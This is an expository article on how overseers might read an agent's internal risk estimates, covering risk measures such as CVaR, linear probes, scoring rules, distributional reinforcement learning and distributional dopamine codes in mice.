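# Reading an agent's internal risk estimates through interpretability

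## What a risk estimate is and how one might be read from inside a network

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute between input and output. Those computations might include an estimate of risk. An agent, meaning a system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, usually acts without knowing for sure what will follow. A robot may slip, a trade may lose money, or a cleanup script may delete the wrong files. If the agent's internal numbers encode an estimate of how an action could turn out, including how likely a bad outcome is, a person overseeing the agent could try to decode that estimate, perhaps before the agent acts.

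We need to define some terms before we can test whether trained agents hold such estimates. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on agents that learn to avoid harm and found no general definition of risk. The most useful vocabulary comes from finance and statistics, and one small example is enough to introduce it.

### Two actions with the same average

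Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 for certain. Action B gives a reward of 11 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 89 with probability 0.01.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. Its *return* is the total reward it collects from a given point on, usually with later rewards counting for less, which is called discounting. Here each action brings a single payment, so the payment is the return. An action's *outcome distribution* is the set of its possible outcomes, each with its probability. A has one possible outcome and B has two.

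The mean of B is 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 89 = 10, the same as A's payoff. An agent that tracks only means cannot tell the two apart.

The *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, separates A from B. For B it is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 99, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 9.95. For A both are zero. But good surprises raise the variance as much as bad ones. An action that nobody would call dangerous, returning 9 nearly always and 109 one time in a hundred, would also have mean 10 and standard deviation 9.95.

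A *tail probability* looks only at the bad side: it is the probability that an outcome is worse than a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, B's is 1%. It would still be 1% if the loss were 8,900 instead of 89. A *quantile* turns the question round and gives the value below which a chosen share of outcomes falls; people in finance call a low quantile the value at risk. B's 1% quantile is −89. Its 5% quantile, though, is 11, because the loss is too rare to reach that far up, and an overseer who looked only at 5% quantiles would rate B as safer than A. (Expectiles, a relative of quantiles that generalises the mean, matter for some of the agents in the next section.)

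*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, fixes this by averaging all the outcomes within a chosen worst fraction of cases. The worst 5% of B's cases consist of the 1% in which it loses 89 and another 4% in which it gains 11, so the CVaR at 5% is (0.01 × −89 + 0.04 × 11) / 0.05 = −9. The worst 1% are all losses, so the CVaR at 1% is −89.

| Measure | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
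| Standard deviation | 0 | 9.95 |
| Probability of a loss | 0 | 1% |
| 5% quantile | 10 | 11 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | −9 |
| CVaR at 1% | 10 | −89 |

The 5% has to be split carefully because the common shortcut, which defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the quantile, works for smooth distributions but not for B. At 5% the shortcut gives 10, since every outcome of B is at or below 11, and counting only outcomes strictly below the quantile gives −89. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) resolves this with a formula that, like the calculation above, counts only as much of the borderline outcome as the chosen fraction needs. *Return Capping* (2025), a paper on training risk-averse agents, gets the same result by averaging the quantiles at every level from zero up to the chosen one.

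The choice of fraction remains a judgement. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) points out that CVaR equals the mean when the fraction is 100% and approaches the worst outcome as the fraction shrinks. For B, CVaR is 11 − 1/α at any fraction α from 1% upwards, which gives 9 at 50%, 1 at 10% and −89 at 1%.

### Chance, ignorance and taste

A walking robot on ice may slip on any given step, however often it has crossed before. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from chance in the world. The same robot on unfamiliar ground may fall into a hole it has never come across. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, because enough exploration would show the robot where the hole is. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use holes and slips in much the same way.

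The line between the two is less firm than their names suggest, because what counts as chance depends on the model one uses. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people usually treat as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still matters for reading an agent, because a single probability can hide it. Suppose one agent has learned from long experience that B loses 1% of the time, while another gives even odds to B losing 0% or 2% of the time. Both should put the chance of a loss on the next try at 1%. A popular way to divide an agent's uncertainty into the two kinds uses Shannon entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one outcome is certain. Both agents have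 a total entropy of 0.081 bits. For the experienced agent, all of it is aleatoric. For the unsure agent, about 0.010 bits are epistemic, which is the amount it could expect to lose by learning the true odds. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use each term for several incompatible quantities, and that the epistemic part calculated this way can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Anyone who claims to have found "epistemic uncertainty" inside a network should therefore say which quantity they measured.

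An agent's *risk attitude* is how much it dislikes or seeks risk, as distinct from how much risk it thinks there is. Suppose two agents both estimate that B loses 89 one time in a hundred. One ranks actions by their mean and is indifferent between A and B. The other ranks them by CVaR at 5% and takes A, because A's CVaR is 10 and B's is −9. Standard reinforcement learning builds the first kind of agent. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) describes the general problem as one in which the designer picks a risk measure to express the agent's preferences, with the plain average as the classic choice.

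An agent's risk estimate and its attitude to risk are hard to distinguish from its behaviour alone. An agent that ranks by the mean but wrongly thinks B loses 2% of the time will value B at 9 and take A, as will the cautious agent with the correct estimate. Gagne and Dayan found a similar problem in people when they reanalysed the choices of 792 participants in a well-known gambling task. They used a model that kept each person's running estimates of the options separate from that person's risk preference. Adding the risk preference improved the fit for about 40% of participants, many of them strongly risk-averse. Under a model without it, the same choices had looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating the last choice. When the researchers simulated risk-averse choosers without that habit, fitting the simpler model still wrongly indicated one. An overseer who infers an agent's beliefs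 about risk from its behaviour can expect similar mistakes, which is a fairly strong reason to examine the agent's internals.

### Where in a network an estimate could sit

A neural network computes its output in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its *activations*, and these change with every input. If an agent holds an estimate of B's risk, researchers would look for it in the activations computed while the agent considers B.

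Most language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as organised around a *residual stream*, a running list of numbers for each token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the list and adds its results to it, so at any depth the list is the sum of what earlier layers have written. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an estimate formed halfway through the network may still be readable near the end.

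The stream also has no preferred axes, because one could rotate it and adjust the model's weights to match without changing what the model does. So there is no reason to expect a single entry to represent risk. An estimate may instead lie along a *direction*, which is a fixed set of coefficients for weighting all the entries so that their sum rises with the risk.

### Training a probe

Researchers look for such directions with a *probe*, a small model that they train to predict some quantity from a larger network's activations. To train a linear probe, they run the agent on thousands of gambles and, at each decision, record the activations x at one chosen layer, often near the middle. They label each gamble 1 if it ended in a loss and 0 if it did not. Then they adjust a set of weights w and a constant b, without changing the agent, until σ(w·x + b) is as close to the labels as possible, where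 σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, they test the probe on gambles that they did not use to fit it. The probe's output for one situation is the *readout*.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers, which take measurements at many places without disturbing them. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 94% of images at the first block they measured and 31% at the last. Later layers cannot add information about a picture that the pixels did not contain, but they can put it in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The printout contains all the information in the photograph, but a person could not use it to recognize the lion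 in time to escape. Because a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, a poor score can mean either that risk information is absent or that it is present in a form the probe cannot easily use.

Probes take little extra compute, because the network computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as prompting a full language model to judge each request, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the work fed into probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The main weakness, according to the paper, was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and jailbreaks remained a problem even after the team improved the design. A probe for risk would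 face the same difficulty when an overseer most needs it, because those situations are likely to be unlike its training examples.

A more fundamental limit, which Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, is that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and some property but doesn't show whether the network uses that information. Testing whether it does requires different experiments.

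### Scoring a readout

The most common score is the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a gamble that ended in a loss, gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUROC measures only the order of the readouts, so a probe that gave 0.2 to every safe gamble and 0.3 to every losing one would have an AUROC of 1, even though its numbers would be worthless as probabilities.

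*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the gambles with a readout of 1%, about 1% should end in a loss. A well-calibrated probe can still fail to distinguish the gambles that end in a loss from those that don't. For example, a probe that gives 1% for each of ten thousand copies of B is well calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. No probe could do better on these gambles if the losses are pure chance, so a low AUROC in an experiment with random outcomes may reflect that randomness rather than a flaw in the probe.

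Two further scores respond to both properties at once. Write p for the predicted probability of a loss and y for the outcome, which is 1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The *Brier score* is (p − y)². The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call such scores strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting the probability it holds. If the loss has probability q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is smallest when p = q.

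Waghmare and Ziegel also note that proper scores can rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently. The choice of score can matter a lot when losses are rare. Suppose a probe gives B a 0.1% chance of a loss, ten times too low. Its expected Brier score is 0.00998, against 0.00990 for the correct forecast, which is less than 1% worse. Its expected log score (with natural logarithms) is 0.070 against 0.056, which is 25% worse. A forecast of exactly zero still does almost as well as the correct one on the Brier score, but its log penalty becomes infinite the first time a loss occurs.

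Researchers also usually fit a probe by minimising its average log score over the training examples. This pushes the probe to forecast the labels well, using anything in the activations that helps.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

When a language model chooses between A and B, at least four different numbers could be called "the risk according to the model".

The *true risk* is a property of the gamble itself, such as B's 1% chance of losing. Whoever built the gamble knows it, but outside a laboratory usually nobody does, so researchers have to rely on how often things went wrong.

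The *agent's own estimate* is whatever the network computes about that risk while choosing. It might be 1% or 0.1%, or there might be no such number. It need not match the actual risk. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general point that an action can be optimal given an agent's beliefs and preferences and still turn out badly, because optimality in that sense does not depend on how well the beliefs fit reality.

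The *spread of the agent's own outputs* is how widely it distributes probability across its possible answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its spread over two options is widest when it would pick each half the time. This could happen simply because the options have equal means. Training the same model to always answer "B" would eliminate the spread without changing how dangerous the gamble is. Even so, researchers often use spread as a proxy for internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the chosen answer for multiple-choice tasks. For free text, it uses *semantic entropy*, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups. The paper describes such measures as proxies that do not capture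 every form of epistemic uncertainty. They are reasonable for factual questions, where the risk is a wrong answer, but much less suitable when the danger lies in what happens after a confident action.

The *stated risk* is what the model reports when someone asks. It is the easiest of the four to obtain, but in small models it can carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when models with 3 to 9 billion parameters are simply asked for a percentage, they give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their outputs separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does, and their internal representations are also informative. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) accordingly measures spread, verbal confidence and a probe's readout as separate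 signals.

An agent's own risk estimate can help an overseer explain the agent's choice, which an outside forecast cannot do even if it is accurate. Suppose an agent takes an action with a 1% risk of harm. If its own estimate was also 1%, it accepted the risk, and its attitude to risk needs to change. If its estimate was zero, it needs better information. An accurate outside forecast would be 1% in both cases. The agent's estimate may also draw on details of the situation that the overseer has not seen, and the overseer can compare it with what the agent says.

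Some evidence suggests that a model's self-assessment matters for its behaviour even where it is a less accurate guide to the facts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined when language models decline to answer a question. The models' reported confidence helped to predict this even after accounting for the confidence that the researchers calculated from output probabilities, although it was the weaker predictor of whether an answer would be correct. An overseer who wants to predict what an agent will do may therefore learn more from an estimate the agent acts on, even if it is mistaken, than from a correct estimate the agent ignores.

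## Agents trained to output a distribution over returns

Risk estimates are easiest to find in agents designed to produce them. The output layer of a *distributional reinforcement learning* agent gives a distribution of possible returns for each available action, instead of an average. An overseer can calculate tail probabilities and CVaR directly from these outputs, without a probe. How reliable the results are depends on how the agent stores and learns the distribution.

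### From an average to a distribution

Ordinary agents learn averages by *temporal-difference learning*, which Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives step by step. Let V(x) be the agent's current estimate of the average return from a situation, or *state*, x. The agent takes a step, receives a reward r and lands in a new state x′, for which it also has an estimate. If both estimates were right, V(x) would on average equal r + γV(x′), where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. So the agent moves V(x) a little towards that target:

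V(x) ← V(x) + α(r + γV(x′) − V(x))

The learning rate α scales each update. Action B ends after one payment, so V(x′) is zero for B. If the agent's estimate for B is 10, a payoff of 11 raises it by α and a loss of 89 lowers it by 99α. Gains are 99 times as common as losses, so the updates cancel on average and the estimate stays around 10, with no separate representation of the loss.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with the whole distribution. Mathematicians had studied return distributions for decades, but mostly for special purposes such as risk-aware control. Write Z(x,a) for the random return after taking action a in state x. The *distributional Bellman equation* is

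Z(x,a) =ᴰ R(x,a) + γZ(X′,A′)

where R is the reward, X′ and A′ are the next state and action, and the small D means that the two sides have the same distribution. In words, the agent takes the distribution it predicts for the next state, shrinks it towards zero by the factor γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results over all the next states that might follow.

Suppose a first step pays 2 and then leads to A or B with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. If A follows, the return is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If B follows, the return is 11.9 with probability 99% and −78.1 with probability 1%. The first step therefore has a return of 11 with probability 50%, 11.9 with probability 49.5% and −78.1 with probability 0.5%. An ordinary agent would pass back only the mean, which is 11.

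Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed *policy* (a fixed rule for choosing actions), repeating this update leads to the true distribution. While the agent is still changing its policy, the average converges but the distribution might not. In their example, two actions have the same mean, but one is safe and the other is a gamble, and a particular way of breaking ties makes the predicted distribution alternate between the two forever. A and B are such a pair, so an overseer reading the predicted distribution for the state before that choice could see the disaster appear and vanish from one update to the next while the mean stays at 10.

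### Fixed outcomes, learned probabilities

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm keeps a summary. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, C51, uses 51 evenly spaced returns, called *atoms*, between a minimum and a maximum that the designer picks. For each action, the network outputs one score per atom, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p₁ to p₅₁ that sum to 1.

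After each step, the agent computes r + γz for every atom z and assigns it the probability that it predicts for z in the next state. These values rarely land exactly on atoms, so the agent splits each one's probability between the two nearest atoms, giving more to the closer one. It moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. The resulting target probabilities are m₁ to m₅₁. Training then reduces −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, which is the log score extended from two possible outcomes to 51. For a one-step gamble like B, the network minimises its expected loss by matching the true frequencies as closely as the atoms allow.

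For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues used a range of −10 to 10. With that range, an agent would record B's gain of 11 as 10 and its loss of 89 as −10. It could still learn that a loss happens 1% of the time, but it could not distinguish a loss of 89 from one of 8,900.

A wider range reduces precision. With 51 atoms from −100 to 100, the spacing is 4. The loss of 89 falls between −92 and −88, and the agent gives a quarter of its probability to the first and three quarters to the second. The gain of 11 falls between 8 and 12 and splits in the same way. The mean stays at 10, but the variance rises from 99 to 102. Action A is distorted more, because its certain 10 becomes an even bet between 8 and 12, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of zero. These errors build up over many steps. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) showed this for a short chain of states in *Statistics and Samples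 in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The categorical method fitted the final reward well but overestimated the variance of the return in earlier states.

### Fixed probabilities, learned outcomes

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the scheme with QR-DQN, an agent that outputs N returns θ₁ to θ_N for each action and treats them as equally likely. This removes the need to choose a range of returns in advance. The i-th output should settle at the τᵢ quantile, where τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N) is the midpoint of the i-th of N equal slices of probability.

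To train an output towards level τ, let u be the target return minus the current estimate θ. The quantile loss is uτ when u is positive and −u(1 − τ) when u is negative. In the simplest form of the algorithm, this gives a very plain update:

- if the target is at or above θ, raise θ by ατ
- if the target is below θ, lower θ by α(1 − τ)

Quantile regression raises an estimate by a step proportional to τ when a target is above it, and lowers it by a step proportional to 1 − τ when a target is below it. These steps balance on average when a fraction τ of the targets falls below the estimate, which makes the estimate the τ-quantile. Unlike in standard temporal-difference learning, the size of each step doesn't depend on how far the estimate is from the target.

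For B, one target in a hundred falls below any estimate between −89 and 11, so the estimate moves by α(τ − 0.01) per try on average. It rises to 11 if τ is above 1% and falls to −89 if τ is below 1%. With 32 quantiles, the lowest τ is 1/64, or 1.56%, so all 32 outputs end up at 11 and none represents the disaster. The agent's mean for B is then 11 instead of 10, so an agent that ranks actions by their mean will now prefer B to A.

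With 200 quantiles, the lowest levels are 0.25%, 0.75% and 1.25%. Two outputs settle at −89 and the other 198 at 11, so the mean is (2 × −89 + 198 × 11)/200 = 10, which is exactly right. But N quantiles miss a single disaster whose probability is below 1/(2N), so 200 quantiles still miss one that is rarer than one in 400.

Learning can also be slow, because each update is small. At a learning rate of 0.1, an output for the 0.25% level that started at 11 would need about 133,000 tries of B on average to fall to −89. Deep networks use optimisers that rescale the steps, so their speed will differ. Practical agents often smooth the loss near zero, which makes their outputs only approximate quantiles. Rowland and colleagues found that the usual smoothing method distorts the learned distribution.

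*Implicit quantile networks*, or IQN, avoid the fixed grid. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the level τ an input to the network, so that one can ask for any quantile, including the 0.1% quantile. In each update the agent draws several levels τ and τ′ at random and applies a smoothed quantile loss to every difference

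r + γZ_τ′(x′,a′) − Z_τ(x,a)

where Z_τ is the network's output at level τ. The size of the network and the amount of training now limit the accuracy. The rare end still gets little practice, though. The researchers found that eight levels per update gave most of the benefit in game scores, but if an agent draws eight levels at random, 92% of its updates contain none below 1%, where B's whole disaster lies. A network can return a number for the 0.1% quantile whether or not training has ever pinned that number down.

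### Expectiles

Rowland and colleagues built a third kind of agent on expectiles. The τ-expectile of a distribution is the value q that minimises the average of (Z − q)², with weight τ on outcomes above q and weight 1 − τ on outcomes below it. At τ = 0.5 it is simply the mean. For B at τ = 0.1, the two sides balance when

0.1 × 0.99 × (11 − q) = 0.9 × 0.01 × (q + 89)

which gives q ≈ 2.67. The 0.1 quantile of B is 11, so here the expectile registers a disaster that the quantile misses. It also responds to severity. If the loss were 8,900, the 0.1 expectile would fall to about −732, while the 0.1 quantile would remain at 11.

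However, an expectile is harder to interpret. B never pays 2.67, and a guaranteed payment of 2.67 would have the same 0.1 expectile. This also caused trouble in training, because the spread collapses if an agent treats its expectiles as possible outcomes and feeds them into the Bellman update. B's expectiles at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 2.67, 10 and 10.89, and three equally likely payoffs of those sizes include no loss. Rowland and colleagues therefore added an *imputation* step. Before each update, the agent searches for a set of outcomes that would produce its current expectiles, and it passes those outcomes through the Bellman equation instead. They compared the results with 1,000 simulated runs on a chain of 15 states. The error stayed fairly low with imputation, but grew with distance from the goal without it.

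### Reading risk from the output layer

For a categorical agent, the probability of a loss is the total probability on atoms below zero. For a quantile agent, it is the share of outputs below zero. With 200 quantiles, CVaR at 5% is the mean of the lowest ten outputs. For B, these are two outputs of −89 and eight of 11, which average −9, the correct value. With IQN, one samples quantile levels between 0 and 5% and averages the outputs. An expectile agent needs the imputation step first.

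This is what an overseer would read for B, assuming that each agent has learned as well as its output layer allows:

| Output layer | Mean | Probability of a loss | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 1% | −9 | −89 |
| 51 atoms, −10 to 10 | 9.8 | 1% | 6 | −10 |
| 51 atoms, −100 to 100 | 10 | 1% | −11.4 | −89 |
| 32 quantiles | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 200 quantiles | 10 | 1% | −9 | −89 |

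Bellemare and colleagues plot the return distributions that a trained C51 agent predicts at one moment in Space Invaders. Three of the available actions fire the laser too early, which eventually makes the agent lose the game. For those three, the network puts a significant probability on a return of zero. For the safe actions, it predicts higher returns with similar distributions, and slightly prefers moving left. An overseer could see from this plot which actions are dangerous, and that they risk a separate outcome, a return of zero, rather than a slightly lower score.

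The game software is deterministic, yet many of the predicted distributions were wide and close to bell-shaped. The researchers attribute this to the way the method spreads probability over its atoms. In Pong, the prediction had two peaks because the agent could not observe the exact timing of a reward. The agent's input also left out past rewards, so the agent kept predicting a reward it had already received. Some of the spread in a readout can come from the algorithm or from what the agent cannot see, so an overseer should not treat all of it as a sign of danger in the world.

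Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the distributions that an agent learned in three small grid worlds. In one world, a goal gives a reward of about 0.3, and another gives about 1.0 three times out of four and about −1.0 otherwise. The learned distributions kept the separate peaks for good and bad outcomes. But they judged the accuracy of these distributions by eye, and a bad outcome with a probability of 25% is much easier to learn than B's 1%.

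Researchers have directly measured the accuracy of predicted return distributions mostly on toy problems. In their 2017 paper, Dabney and colleagues trained a 32-quantile learner for 10,000 episodes in a two-room grid where random gusts moved the agent, then compared its predictions at the starting state with 1,000 simulated runs. The average distance between matching quantiles shrank during training. This is encouraging, but the average can be small even when predictions for the worst 1% of returns are badly wrong. For Atari, these papers mainly report game scores. The median score over 57 games, as a percentage of a human player's, was 79% for DQN (the standard agent that learns averages), 178% for C51 and 211% for QR-DQN. These scores suggest that learning distributions helps agents play, but they do not measure whether agents lose 5% of the time when they predict a 5% chance of losing.

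Theory gives only a modest guarantee that these outputs are accurate. Rowland and colleagues prove that Bellman updates cannot in general learn the categorical or quantile outputs exactly, even in a small world whose rules the learner fully knows, because the update needs the entire next distribution and the output layer keeps only a summary of it. They also show that when K atoms span all possible returns, the outputs amount to slightly smoothed tail probabilities with an average error of at most γ/(2(1 − γ)(K − 1)). With 51 atoms and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 0.99, which is almost useless because a probability can't be off by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 5,000 atoms. They add that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice, so the bound probably describes the worst case better than it describes typical agents.

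### Choosing actions by the tail

An agent that has a return distribution can use it to act cautiously. Dabney and colleagues did this in the 2018 paper by changing how IQN samples. To rank actions by CVaR at 10%, the agent draws its quantile levels from between 0 and 0.1 instead of between 0 and 1. They tested cautious policies on six Atari games. Two cautious variants clearly beat the ordinary one on Asterix and Assault, while the one based on CVaR did somewhat worse than the ordinary one on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The researchers had no firm explanation for the gains, but they suggested that caution may keep an agent alive longer, which earns points in many games.

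Théate and Ernst instead score each action by a weighted sum of its mean return and a risk measure. Their experiments use half the mean plus half the 10% quantile. In the grid world with the two goals, DQN earned 0.3 on average, with a 10% quantile of −1.246, while the cautious agent earned 0.1 on average, with a 10% quantile of −0.126. In another world, where the shortest route passes a trap, caution lowered the average only from 0.347 to 0.333 and raised the 10% quantile from −1.03 to 0.018. The same rule would rank B above A, by 10.5 to 10, because B's loss is too rare to affect its 10% quantile.

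Ranking by CVaR at every step can also make an agent's choices inconsistent. Gagne and Dayan describe an agent that applies CVaR at 10% throughout. It has a 90% chance of receiving 2 immediately and a 10% chance of facing a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. At the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second choice, the gamble's CVaR is −2 and it takes the certain 0. An overseer who reads the return distribution for the original plan will then mispredict what the agent does. One remedy is to adjust the CVaR fraction as events unfold, so that later choices stay consistent with the first assessment. Another is to nest the risk calculations, but in one of their examples this makes the agent accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid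 an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

Distributional methods are now standard tools. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes choosing a risk measure as choosing which quantiles to average and how to weight them. *Plasticine*, a 2025 project on deep reinforcement learning agents' ability to keep learning, still describes C51 with the original atoms and loss. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists communications, transport and algorithm discovery among the fields where distributional methods have worked well. The algorithms have also inspired research on the brain. In *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026) use a categorical output to model reward-sensitive neurons. They distort the learned distribution to imitate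 optimism, and find that a coarse set of atoms can by itself prevent a simulated agent from abandoning an old choice.

The use closest to an overseer's needs is predicting harm separately from reward. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an IQN predicts the distribution of safety costs, and the agent computes CVaR from the upper quantiles because higher costs are worse.

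### What the distribution leaves out

Many distributional agents represent the tail of the return distribution in their output layer without being especially averse to it. C51 and QR-DQN both choose the action with the highest mean, so the tail affects the choice only by lowering the mean. If someone overwrote the two readings of −89 in the 200-quantile agent with 11, B's mean would rise to 11 and the agent would prefer B to A. Replacing all 200 readings with 10 would also remove the risk, but the mean would stay at 10 and the agent would remain indifferent between A and B. So even an accurate readout of the risk an agent has learned about can explain little about why it acted.

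The distribution also covers only the reward that the designer chose. If a cleanup script earns reward for freeing disk space and no penalty for deleting the wrong files, then deleting someone's only copy of their thesis will appear as a good outcome with low variance. A separate output for safety costs helps only with harms that someone has defined as costs. Discounting also shrinks later harms. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 89 that occurs 200 steps from now enters the distribution as a loss of about 12. Because the return is a total, a value of −89 could come from one catastrophe or 89 minor problems.

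An agent can output a narrow distribution even when it has little data. As Bellemare and colleagues stress, the return distribution covers aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. An agent that has tried B ten times has a 90% chance of never having encountered the loss. If so, its output layer could put all the probability on a return of 11, just as it would after a million tries of an action that always yields 11. Zhang and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty separately, as the gap between the estimated distribution and the true one. They show that in small worlds, under mild conditions, an amount of data proportional to 1/ε² is enough to bring every tail probability within ε of its true value, so halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as much data. The guarantee assumes equally many samples of every action in every state, which an agent that learns by acting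 does not gather.

Jensen illustrates the consequence with a grid that has a cliff along one edge. The reward is -100 for falling off, +50 for reaching the goal and -1 for every other step. The agent always starts in the same corner and takes the action it estimates to be best. Early in training, it has learned that the cliff is bad but not where the goal is. By the end, its values are close to correct along its usual route, but not for distant states it seldom or never reaches. Jensen's agent learns average returns, but an agent that learns distributions from the same experience has no more information about those states. Its output layer will still produce a complete distribution for them, with a tail probability and a CVaR that look as precise as any others.

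## How populations of neurons in the brain encode reward distributions

The designer of a distributional agent knows which output represents which quantile, so an overseer can calculate risk directly from the outputs. Neurons have no such labels, so to find out whether an animal has learned a distribution of rewards, neuroscientists have to record many cells, work out what each one contributes, and compare the result with the rewards the animal has experienced. Anyone trying to read risk from a network that wasn't designed to report it faces much the same problem.

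### One distribution, many neurons

In a *population code*, the joint activity of many neurons represents something that no single neuron represents alone. The leading proposal for reward distributions uses expectiles. Suppose an odour tells a thirsty mouse that it will get either 2 or 6 microlitres (µl) of water, with equal probability. Each neuron learns at one rate, α⁺, from rewards above its prediction and at another, α⁻, from rewards below it. Its prediction settles at the τ-expectile of the reward, where τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). For this odour, that is 2 + 4τ. Here are the predictions of three such neurons for this "Variable" odour, for a "Fixed" odour that always brings 4 µl, and for one that brings nothing:

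| Neuron | Nothing | Fixed | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| τ = 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 5.6 |

Researchers call a neuron optimistic if its prediction settles above the mean and pessimistic if it settles below. A prediction of 2.4 µl could come from a pessimistic neuron and the Variable odour, or from any neuron and an odour that always brings 2.4 µl, so one neuron's prediction is not enough to identify the distribution. Researchers can tell the distributions apart by the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic neurons' predictions, which is 3.2 µl for Variable and zero for Fixed.

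Averaging the three neurons gives 4 µl for both odours, which hides the difference. This may partly explain why earlier work found only averages. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, concluded that dopamine neurons' responses to cues appear to code expected value, because the responses did not differ between a likely small reward and an unlikely large one with the same mean.

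### Seven sizes of reward

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. The standard theory holds that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the error from temporal-difference learning. They fire faster than usual when a reward exceeds the prediction and slower when it falls short. The theory also assumes that these neurons all share one prediction, the mean. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) tested this assumption by reanalysing earlier recordings from mice.

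In the main experiment, a mouse received a randomly chosen amount of water: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 µl. A neuron's *reversal point* is the reward size at which it switches from firing slower than usual to firing faster, so it indicates the neuron's prediction. Among 40 dopamine neurons from five mice, some switched between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. If all the neurons shared a prediction, they would have switched at about the same size. When the reward was 5 µl, 13 neurons fired significantly faster than usual and 10 significantly slower.

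Differences between animals cannot explain all of this, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 responded above baseline and 5 below to the same 5 µl reward. Random noise cannot explain all of it either. The researchers randomly split the trials in half 1,000 times and estimated each neuron's reversal point separately in each half. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.58.

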